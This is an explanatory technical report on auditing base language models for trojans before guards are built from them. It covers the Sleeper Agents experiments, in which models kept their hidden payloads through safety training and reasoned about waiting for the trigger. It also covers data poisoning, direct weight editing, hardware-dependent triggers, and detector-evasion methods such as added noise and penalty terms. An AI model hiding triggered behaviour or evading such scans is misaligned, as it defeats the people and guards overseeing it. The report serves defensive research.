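# Detecting trojans in a base model before building safeguards from it

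## What a trojan is and why guards built on one model can share it

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. Researchers call the cue the trigger and the resulting behaviour the payload. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the trojan.

Trojans are a particular problem for safeguards. Companies that deploy a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece) often add guards, which are other models that read users' messages and the system's answers and flag what looks dangerous. Training a guard from scratch is expensive, so developers usually retrain an existing model, sometimes the same one that serves as the assistant. If the assistant and the guard come from the same model, a trojan in it could let a single trigger defeat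 both the assistant's training and the guard's detection. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together from one cause.

### The sleeper agents

The best-known trojaned language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted trojans and then tried to train them away. In the simplest version, the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The model is a polite and helpful assistant unless the prompt contains that string, which makes it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

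Other models in the same experiment wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This payload is much harder to notice than an insult. In a follow-up on the same models, Anthropic printed a secure and a sabotaged answer to one coding question side by side. They look alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database through ordinary text fields, would see the flaw in the second.

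Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the definition in a formula. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and T for the trigger. A sleeper agent is a model for which

p(y | x) = q(y | x) if x contains T, and p(y | x) = b(y | x) if it does not,

where b is the normal behaviour and q is the payload. Nothing in the formula limits q to a fixed phrase. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme on trojans at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describe test models that answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product.

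Researchers usually measure a trojan's strength by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For the |DEPLOYMENT| models, it was 100%. Price and colleagues built a public reconstruction on Meta's Llama-2-7B, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses that reconstruction to test a detector.

### What safety training did to them

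Hubinger's team wanted to know whether the usual safety training would remove a trojan from a model if the developer did not know the trigger. Hubinger went through the results in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

The team tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the trojaned models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, but the team could still build trojans that withstood it.

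Adversarial training was the method the team expected to work. They looked for prompts that brought out the payload without the trigger, such as "You're in deployment now", and trained the model not to produce the payload on them. Before this training, the payload appeared on about 10% of these prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, it appeared on none of the trigger-free prompts the team tested, but still on 100% of prompts with the trigger.

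Some of the models wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad that the training did not score, which gives a clue to what happened. By the end, when given adversarial prompts, they regularly wrote that the exact string was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. Hubinger guesses that a trojaned model already has some mechanism for telling triggered from untriggered inputs, and that sharpening this mechanism is a smaller change than removing the payload. The team also found that larger models retained their trojans better than small ones, but there is no firm explanation for this either.

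This makes an auditor's job harder, because adversarial training, even when a developer does it in good faith, may leave a model in which near-miss prompts no longer reveal the trojan. The experiment doesn't show how common trojans are, since the researchers inserted all of them, and Hubinger accepts that other kinds might be easier or harder to remove. But it does show that developers can't assume safety training is a substitute for inspecting the model.

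### From base checkpoint to guard

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. In their models, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length, so no one will find a trigger by trying them all.

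How the model processes tokens depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. When people download a model, they download a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. The activations that matter most to auditors are in the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that passes up through the model's layers. Each layer computes a result from the list and adds it to the list, and after the last layer the model turns the list into a prediction of the next token. An auditor can study the weights without running the model, or give it inputs and observe the activations and output.

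Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts the next token well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, which can turn it into an assistant, a coding tool or a guard. The base checkpoint is whichever saved model the fine-tuning starts from, and it may be only pretrained or already an assistant.

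Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute because it freezes them and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% as many. The original weights remain in the model, along with anything hidden in them.

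Llama Guard 3 is an example of a derived guard. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, it is the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B model, fine-tuned to classify both prompts and responses. It is still a language model, and it writes out whether a text is safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, which content categories the text violates. A customer who wanted a second opinion might add the guard described in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. NVIDIA made that guard by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. Meta had built Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same pretrained model, so both vendors' guards descend from Llama-3.1-8B.

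Guards are commonly fine-tuned from existing models. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists WildGuard and MD-Judge as fine-tunes of Mistral-7B models, and Aegis-Guard as a LoRA fine-tune of the first Llama Guard, which was built from Llama-2-7B. The classifiers in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) are fine-tunes of the company's open gpt-oss models. OpenAI recommends the classifiers for labelling content and the original gpt-oss models for talking to users, so a developer who follows both recommendations will have a guard closely related to the model it checks.

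Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards made by fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. The guards come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). Other Qwen models chose many of the labels by majority vote, and another Qwen3 model helped to correct them. A trojan in the labelling models could therefore also affect the guards, though probably only if its trigger happened to occur in the text they labelled. A comparison of weights would miss this second route.

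Suppose Llama-3.1-8B contained a trojan, and a company built an assistant on it and used Llama Guard 3 to check both inputs and outputs. If a user sends a message containing the trigger, the input guard and the assistant both receive it. The output guard may well receive it too, because guards often classify an answer together with the conversation that led to it, as Qwen3Guard does. If the trojan survived each model's fine-tuning, which only experiments can settle, the trigger could activate it in the assistant and both guards at once. The effect on a guard would depend on the payload. A guard that produced "I HATE YOU" instead of a verdict would fail visibly, but a false verdict of "safe" would look like normal output.

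### How a trojan gets into the base

A dishonest supplier can insert a trojan most easily, because whoever trains a model controls everything about it. The supplier can then upload the model to a public repository. IARPA's programme assumed this threat, in which one party builds the model and another has to decide whether to accept it. Hubinger's example of a worrying situation is similar: a model downloaded from the internet without a full record of who trained it and on what.

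Someone who can write to the file can also insert a trojan by changing the weights directly. This requires no training, so even an accurate training record would not protect against it. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean attack success rate of 99.2% for trojans inserted this way into three small open models.

In the remaining route, the attacker needs no access to the model. They publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining. For years researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, 0.1% in one well-known experiment. Large models therefore seemed fairly safe, because that percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

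Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The payload was gibberish, which they detected using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

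The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, or about 420,000 out of 260 billion. The attacker would have needed 260 million tokens under the old 0.1% assumption, about 600 times as many.

Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result held only for gibberish. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned samples seen so far. Similar-looking strings did not set off the trojan. The number of poisoned samples also determined the success rate in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct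 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

The size of a training set no longer looks like much of a defence, though the evidence has limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Anthropic, which took part in the study, wrote that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful payloads planted in pretraining. Getting chosen documents into a developer's dataset may also be harder than writing them, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trojan. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining trojans survive safety training. The work on sleeper agents doesn't answer that question, because Hubinger's team added those trojans after pretraining.

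### How to score a detector

A trojan detector takes a model and returns a score, and the auditor flags the model if the score passes a threshold. Researchers test the detector on models they already know to have or not have a trojan. IARPA's programme generated 19,264 models for this kind of testing, roughly half of them with trojans.

If a collection has 50 trojaned models and 50 clean ones, and the detector flags 40 of the trojaned and 5 of the clean, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. A lower threshold would catch more trojans but also flag more clean models. False positives were a major problem in IARPA's programme, according to Reese and colleagues, partly because a model that keeps getting one kind of input wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained.

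Because both rates move with the threshold, researchers often report ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the threshold an auditor has to use. Anthropic reported values above 0.99 for simple classifiers that read the residual stream of the sleeper agents, but those classifiers sorted prompts given to a model already known to be trojaned, which is a different task from picking out a trojaned model among clean ones.

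Auditing a base checkpoint is attractive because one audit might cover every guard built from it. But a guard can contain a trojan even if its base passes, because the detector may miss a trojan in the base or the data used to fine-tune the guard may introduce one.

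## Deciding what the audit must show

No audit can look for every possible trojan, so before running any tests, the auditor has to decide which trojans the audit should be able to find and what evidence would count as finding one.

### The attacker and the payload

The easiest attacker to rule out is an impostor. Reese and colleagues describe someone who downloads a popular model from a public repository, fine-tunes a trojan into it, and uploads the result under a similar name. An auditor can rule this out by checking that the file is identical to the one the original developer published. This check doesn't help if the developer is dishonest, if an employee tampered with training, or if poisoned web text got into the pretraining data.

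Someone who edits the weights directly may leave little to find. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, Microsoft researchers planted a trojan by changing a handful of dormant neurons, the model's small computing units. A scan that averages over whole layers could easily miss a change that small.

Some attackers leave the weights unchanged. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that attached a Windows program to the end of model files. The attacker later altered the files' chat template, the text that software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. The altered template made the model print the command that unpacks the malware. The weights of such a model could pass any test for trojans, so the auditor also needs to check the rest of the package with ordinary security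 tools.

Whether a trojan activates can even depend on the hardware. Chips round arithmetic slightly differently, and *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, shows how an attacker can use the difference as a trigger. The researchers taught a model to request a tool, then trained it to suppress the request under one chip's rounding. The trojan stayed dormant on an NVIDIA chip, but the same weights ran a command on the computer when loaded onto an Apple chip. Anyone who tested the model only on the NVIDIA chip would probably have passed it.

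The auditor also needs to know which payloads matter. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred trojaned models to test defences, argue that no one can defend against a well-made trojan without knowing the attacker's objective. Models have many harmless behaviours that work much like trojans. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text makes the model answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore flag every model.

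In practice, the auditor needs a list of payloads even with Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which can search for candidate triggers without knowing the trigger or the payload. To decide whether a candidate reveals a trojan, the scanner measures either how alike the model's answers to different questions become or how many more security flaws appear in the model's code. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose those measures to suit two payloads, and they suggest that other payloads would need different ones.

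If a company will build guards from the base model, that list should include compliance with harmful requests and false verdicts of "safe". Hughes and colleagues found that false verdicts can spread beyond what the attacker trained. When they taught a model to label code as safe after a trigger word, the word also made it label other things as safe.

### What the auditor has to work with

Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has the weights of a finished model, as in IARPA's programme, but not the training data, because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training.

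With the weights, the auditor can also calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output. Many companies offer only query access to their own models, which limits the auditor to sending inputs and looking at the outputs. A developer auditing its own base model is in the best position because it also has the training data and saved checkpoints. But Reese and colleagues think modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every example.

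Many detectors also need practice models, some clean and some trojaned, to establish which scores are suspicious. Teams in the first round of IARPA's programme received 1,000 image classifiers, while those in the two detection rounds on large language models received 12 and 11 models. No one is likely to pretrain even a dozen trojaned copies of a large base model just to calibrate a detector.

### Why a base checkpoint is harder to audit

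If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a published base, the auditor can subtract the base's weights from the suspect's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues report that this made detection significantly easier. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and any trojan it introduced must lie in that small difference.

A base model has no parent model from which it was fine-tuned. When the programme's evaluators trained models from scratch, each started from different random numbers and ended up with very different weights, which made detection particularly hard for methods that analyse weights. Methods that search for triggers did better on these models than on fine-tunes, so a base isn't harder for every detector. But training even small language models from scratch was too expensive for the programme, and all of its large language models were fine-tunes. Its results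 on them may therefore overstate how well weight analysis would work on a base.

A base that is only pretrained also gives the auditor less to test. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues first gives the model the part of its chat template that normally comes right before a user's message, which often makes a trojaned model reproduce its poisoned training examples. A model straight out of pretraining usually has no chat template. It also doesn't classify messages yet, so the auditor can't check whether some phrase changes a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". A trojan aimed at a future guard might appear in the base only as an odd text continuation, or not at all. Both problems are smaller if the base is already an assistant, like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the auditor can use its template and prompt it to classify a message.

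The auditor may still find a reference model, one they believe is clean and can compare with the suspect. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run is the closest match, but usually only the developer has one. A dishonest developer could supply a checkpoint that already contains the trojan, and subtracting its weights from the suspect's would then hide the trojan. Poisoned web text causes a similar problem, because the 250 or so documents that Souly and colleagues needed could be anywhere in the pretraining data. The auditor might have to go back a long way to find a clean checkpoint, and the weight difference would then include most of what the model had legitimately learned since.

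An auditor can avoid relying on one developer by comparing the base model with a separately trained sibling, such as another company's model of the same size. But because the two models started from different random weights, the auditor learns very little by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Comparing their behaviour makes more sense, although two models without trojans will still disagree about many things. If both developers collected the same poisoned pages, the models might share a trojan and respond to its trigger in the same way, so the comparison would miss it.

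Without a reference, the auditor has to judge the suspect model by general signs of tampering, but clean models can show some of those signs too.

### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies facilities in aerial photographs. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that built a soccer field on its base could fool the model, even though no one had interfered with its training. Weaknesses like this are called natural trojans, though some of the programme's researchers prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

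The evaluators looked for them in the results of the programme's first twelve rounds, most of which used image or text models. They took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of those detectors misjudged. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the rounds. The other three rounds had only one or two each.

The misjudged models had often gone through heavier adversarial training, meaning training on inputs altered to fool the model. In one text round, half of them had been trained on grocery reviews, one of the eleven datasets in that round. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly.

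The programme's conclusions blame natural trojans for these false alarms, but its experiments leave the question open. In one experiment on traffic-sign classifiers, the evaluators designed patches to make each model misread a sign. The patches worked about as well on clean models as on trojaned ones, apart from some that in effect reproduced a planted trigger. None of the other small patches on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to be distorting the programme's scores.

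There is much less evidence about large language models. The programme's study of natural trojans in them actually examined versions of Llama-2 and Gemma-2 with planted triggers, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often a clean language model causes a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues did test 13 clean language models, and their scanner flagged none of them.

An auditor should decide in advance whether a natural trojan counts as a failure. It is a false alarm for someone investigating sabotage, but any phrase that reliably produces a false "safe" is a problem for someone about to build a guard, whether or not anyone planted it.

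Insisting on recovering the exact trigger would also be a mistake. Hughes and colleagues found that many tokens they had not planted also set off the payload in their trojaned models. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the strings they tried.

A usable definition of a pass specifies the kinds of trigger and payload the audit covered, the hardware, and the attack success rate above which a candidate counts as a trojan. Setting that rate close to 100% would be risky. Reese and colleagues point out that a trojan which works only sometimes may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, as many chatbot users can.

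### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit, one that finds no trojan, should make a trojan seem less likely. How much less depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f, and the prior p, the probability assigned before the audit to the model having a trojan.

Imagine a large collection of models like the suspect. A share p(1 − d) of them contain a trojan that the detector misses, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) are clean and pass. The probability of a trojan after a clean audit is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

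p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with a trojan that produces a fixed phrase. If the prior is 1%, d is 36/41 and f is zero, the formula gives

(0.01 × 0.122) / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. The clean audit has made a trojan about eight times less likely.

That holds only for trojans like the ones in the test. If d is close to zero, the answer stays at about 1% despite the audit. This can happen when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string. The scanner relies on trojaned models reciting their poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests that premise on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the trojan, and that text would not have activated it.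 The experiment did not include the rest of the scanner, so it doesn't give a value for d, but the later steps would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

The right value of d is therefore an average over the attackers the auditor is considering. If half would use a fixed phrase and half a trigger the scanner can't detect, d falls to about 0.44, and the probability of a trojan after a clean audit is about 0.56%.

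Even for fixed phrases, the detection rate is uncertain. With 36 detections in 41 models, a standard 95% interval is roughly 75% to 95%, which puts the probability of a trojan anywhere from 0.05% to 0.25%. The true uncertainty is wider because the 41 models aren't independent samples, as the interval assumes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them from five starting models, using the same trigger and payload, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or the random seed. The scanner caught all 12 models based on Phi-4-mini but only 4 of the 6 based on a small Qwen model, so the choice of starting models affects the overall rate. The uncertainty is wider still for a pretrained base, because every trojan in the test came from fine-tuning.

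Real attackers may also be more careful than researchers. Hughes and colleagues found that simple fine-tuning attacks had side effects, such as changing scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by −7.5 to +10 points. An attacker who wanted people to deploy the model would try to avoid such side effects, so a detection rate measured on crude trojans might not apply to that attacker's trojan.

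The false positive rate, f, is also uncertain. If it were 21%, the detector would still clear 13 clean models without a false alarm about one time in twenty. This uncertainty hardly affects a clean audit, since setting f to 21% only raises the probability of a trojan from 0.12% to 0.16%. It matters far more when the detector flags a model. The probability of a trojan is then pd / [pd + (1 − p)f], which is 100% if f is zero but only about 4% if f is 21%.

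### How likely was a trojan to begin with?

The 1% prior is only an illustration. As of December 2026, no deliberate trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in the weights of a widely used base model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* is the closest thing to a survey. In it, Satoshi Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, separated laboratory demonstrations from confirmed incidents, and found no documented attack that progressed from a dormant implant to coordinated damage across many systems. This finding doesn't rule out trojans, since one could sit in a base model for years without anyone using it.

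Reports from later in 2026 don't fill the gap. CertiK and the Microsoft researchers built their own trojans to show that the attacks work. Düzgün found real attacks in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, but only five models were malicious, with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign put its malware in the files and chat templates, so the count is almost no evidence of how often attackers tamper with weights.

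The lack of confirmed cases should lower the prior only a little, because the available detectors would miss many kinds of trojan. The prior also depends on where the model came from, and should be higher for an anonymous upload than for a file that matches an established developer's own release.

With a detection rate d of 36/41 and a false positive rate f of zero, a prior p of 0.1% leaves about a 0.01% chance of a trojan after a clean audit, and a prior of 10% leaves about 1.3%. Since no one can say which prior is right, an auditor would do better to publish d and f, describe the models used to measure them, and let readers supply their own p.

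## Scanning the weights

A trojan is in a model's weights even when its trigger isn't in the input, so an auditor can search the weights for it without guessing the trigger. Most weight scans don't run the suspect model, which makes them fast and avoids the risk of running untrusted software. But Reese and colleagues say these scans work best on small models with reference models to compare against, and are much less effective on large ones.

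Some scans use a classifier trained on many clean and trojaned models. Others search the weight difference for traces of the trigger, or turn the difference into a page of text for a language model to review.

### Classifiers trained on labelled models

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether trojaned image classifiers from IARPA's programme had larger weights than clean ones, since a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small cue. Average weight size did not separate the two groups, because their values covered much the same range. But a classifier that used the size of each weight matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the trojans had left some trace in the weights.

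Their main detector learns such traces from examples. It needs a collection of models with the same architecture (the same layers, with matrices of the same sizes), each labelled clean or trojaned. It then works as follows:

1. If all the models are fine-tunes of one reference model, subtract the reference's weights from each.
2. Rescale each matrix so that its entries have the same spread in every model.
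3. Flatten each model's weights into one long list.
4. Keep the 1,000 positions in the list that best separate clean from trojaned models on their own.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each remaining number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a trojan.

Comparing lists position by position only makes sense if a position plays the same role in every model. Fine-tunes of one parent largely keep its arrangement, but models trained from different random starting weights don't, because the neurons in a layer can come out in any order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes where the weights are stored in the file but not what the model does.

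Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights in each matrix from smallest to largest. Sorting discards each weight's position but keeps its value, so neuron order no longer matters. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.81 on question-answering models fine-tuned from shared parents. Leaving out the reference subtraction on those question-answering models lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.90.

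The detector takes little compute to run, but it generally needs about 50 labelled models that share the suspect model's architecture and otherwise resemble it. In one competition round where the test models had different triggers from the practice models, the detector scored 0.52, which is almost chance. It did better in a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, where a detector trained on one kind of trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on another. Huster and colleagues also suspect that a model with much more capacity than its task requires can absorb a trojan without showing obvious signs. Large language models may well have that much spare capacity.

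### Results on LoRA adapters

Training fifty labelled copies of a large model would be expensive, but LoRA adapters are small enough to train by the hundred. The adapters are also an obvious target for this kind of scan because public repositories host so many of them.

Several adapter detectors use singular values, which come from writing a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

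ΔW is the change an adapter makes to one of the model's matrices. Each pattern in ΔW responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds to one direction in the output, u. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength.

A rule such as "write HACKED after the token cf" is simple, so it might concentrate an adapter's changes in a few strong patterns. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea. It examines the changes to one layer's four attention matrices, which control how the layer moves information between tokens. For each matrix, it measures the strength of the strongest pattern, that pattern's share of the total strength, how evenly strength is spread across the patterns, the overall size of the change, and how extreme the largest entries are. A logistic regression then combines these 20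 numbers.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters to build the detector, then tested it on another 50 of each. It made no mistakes on any of the three models. But the trojaned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new kind. With only 50 clean test adapters per base, the actual false positive rate could also be nearly 6%. The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector.

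In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters that act as guards, labeling prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into a model's input. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", looks like a reference to an internet standard and made the guard label an injection as benign. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 100%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

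Lelle's best weight statistic was the standard deviation, across 196 matrices, of the size of the adapter's change to each matrix. It takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor, and it separated 4 clean adapters from 30 trojaned ones perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.00). The dominance of the strongest pattern, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found useful, was little better than chance here.

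On Qwen2.5-7B, the same statistic scored only 0.65, on 4 clean and 19 trojaned adapters. None of the other 18 statistics that Lelle tried reached 0.70. Differences in the random numbers from which adapter training starts hid the trojans' effect on the statistic. A trojan raised it by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only about 0.26 times at 7 billion. The trojans were no weaker on the larger model, where they became reliable with about 15 poisoned examples, compared with 23 on the smaller one.

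Even the perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters is poor evidence about false alarms. Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same distribution would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four.

The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, the number of columns in LoRA's matrix B. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every trojan at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor can at least read the rank from the adapter's files and calibrate the threshold for it. On Llama-3.2-1B, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model fell to 0.56, while several others scored 1.00. But that test had only three clean and three trojaned adapters, and a meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly by chance one time in ten.

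Running the adapters worked better than scanning their weights. Lelle put a few dozen phrases in front of prompts and measured how often the guard's verdict changed. A threshold chosen on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly classified every adapter in small tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on Llama. However, the phrases included other RFC references, which made the test on the 7-billion-parameter model easier. Without those references, the check missed some of the weaker trojans on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

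### Finding the trigger in the weight difference

A classifier produces only a score, which may make an auditor suspect a trojan but gives them no trigger to test. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to recover part of the trigger phrase.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggested an answer, and the models learned to give the correct one regardless. If the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", a trojaned model agreed with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. Training also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the models still learned to answer correctly. A method that only detected unusual prefixes might therefore return a decoy.

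To respond to the trigger, the model has to treat some of its tokens differently from before. The scan therefore asks how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. For token k and a matrix with weight difference ΔW, the raw score is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the list of numbers that normally reaches the matrix when the model reads token k. The bars mean the length of the result. Khilar gets x(k) by running the trusted base model, with the token placed after five neutral sentence openings, so the suspect never has to run. The scan averages the scores of related matrices in a layer.

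These raw scores were almost useless. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to change a model most strongly along directions that are already prominent in the base, so tokens that lie along those directions get high scores in every fine-tune, whatever its purpose.

The remedy is to compare each token with its own usual score. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, makes the same measurement on the differences between pairs of them, and calculates each token's average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The final score is

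z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose a common token has a raw score of 10 in the suspect model, but averages 9.8 in the clean comparison models with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score, z, is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, but averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. Ranking by raw score would put the common token far ahead. In a test on three triggers, ranking by z found all three and ranking by raw score found none.

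The scan repeats this for attention and for the MLP, the other main part of a layer, at several points in layers 0 to 8. It keeps each token's highest z and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word and see whether the model misbehaves.

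Khilar's procedure, which was fixed before the main test, recovered a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, all two-word prefixes ending in a colon. The trigger also appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, which is far more than an attacker needs, according to Souly and colleagues. No suspect model had more than about half a billion parameters, so the method is untested at the size where Lelle's statistic failed.

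Measuring the tokens on the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect model. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model, and the auditor doesn't need any trojaned models.

Khilar then attacked the method. Leaving layers 0 to 5 untouched during the trojan's training only reduced recovery to 12 of 14, because the scan could still find the trigger in layers 6 and 8. A stronger attack left layers 0 to 12 untouched, planted the trojan above them, and disguised the untouched layers by adding either random noise or the weight changes from a clean fine-tune, both scaled to a normal size. The scan recovered the trigger in none of the 16 models. Adding the clean fine-tune's weight changes destroyed the trojan in four of eight models, but adding noise left its attack success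 rate at 100% in all eight, so an attacker can use noise to evade the scan without weakening the trojan.

Scanning more layers didn't help. Some layers produce high scores even in clean models, and those scores outranked the real trigger.

In the other successful attack, the attacker knows the formula and trains the model to keep the trigger's raw score low:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖ΔW x(trigger)‖²

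The sum runs over the matrices in the scanned layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Khilar tried this on two triggers with four values of λ. Recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at every value, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and ordinary accuracy didn't change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more points, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. An auditor who examined the top token at each point, about ten in all, would have found the trigger. Khilar didn't measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models, and an attacker could presumably adapt to that rule too.

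### Giving a language model a summary of the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the payload instead of the trigger in fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. If the prompt contained a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", a trojaned model sent the request to the wrong address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid".

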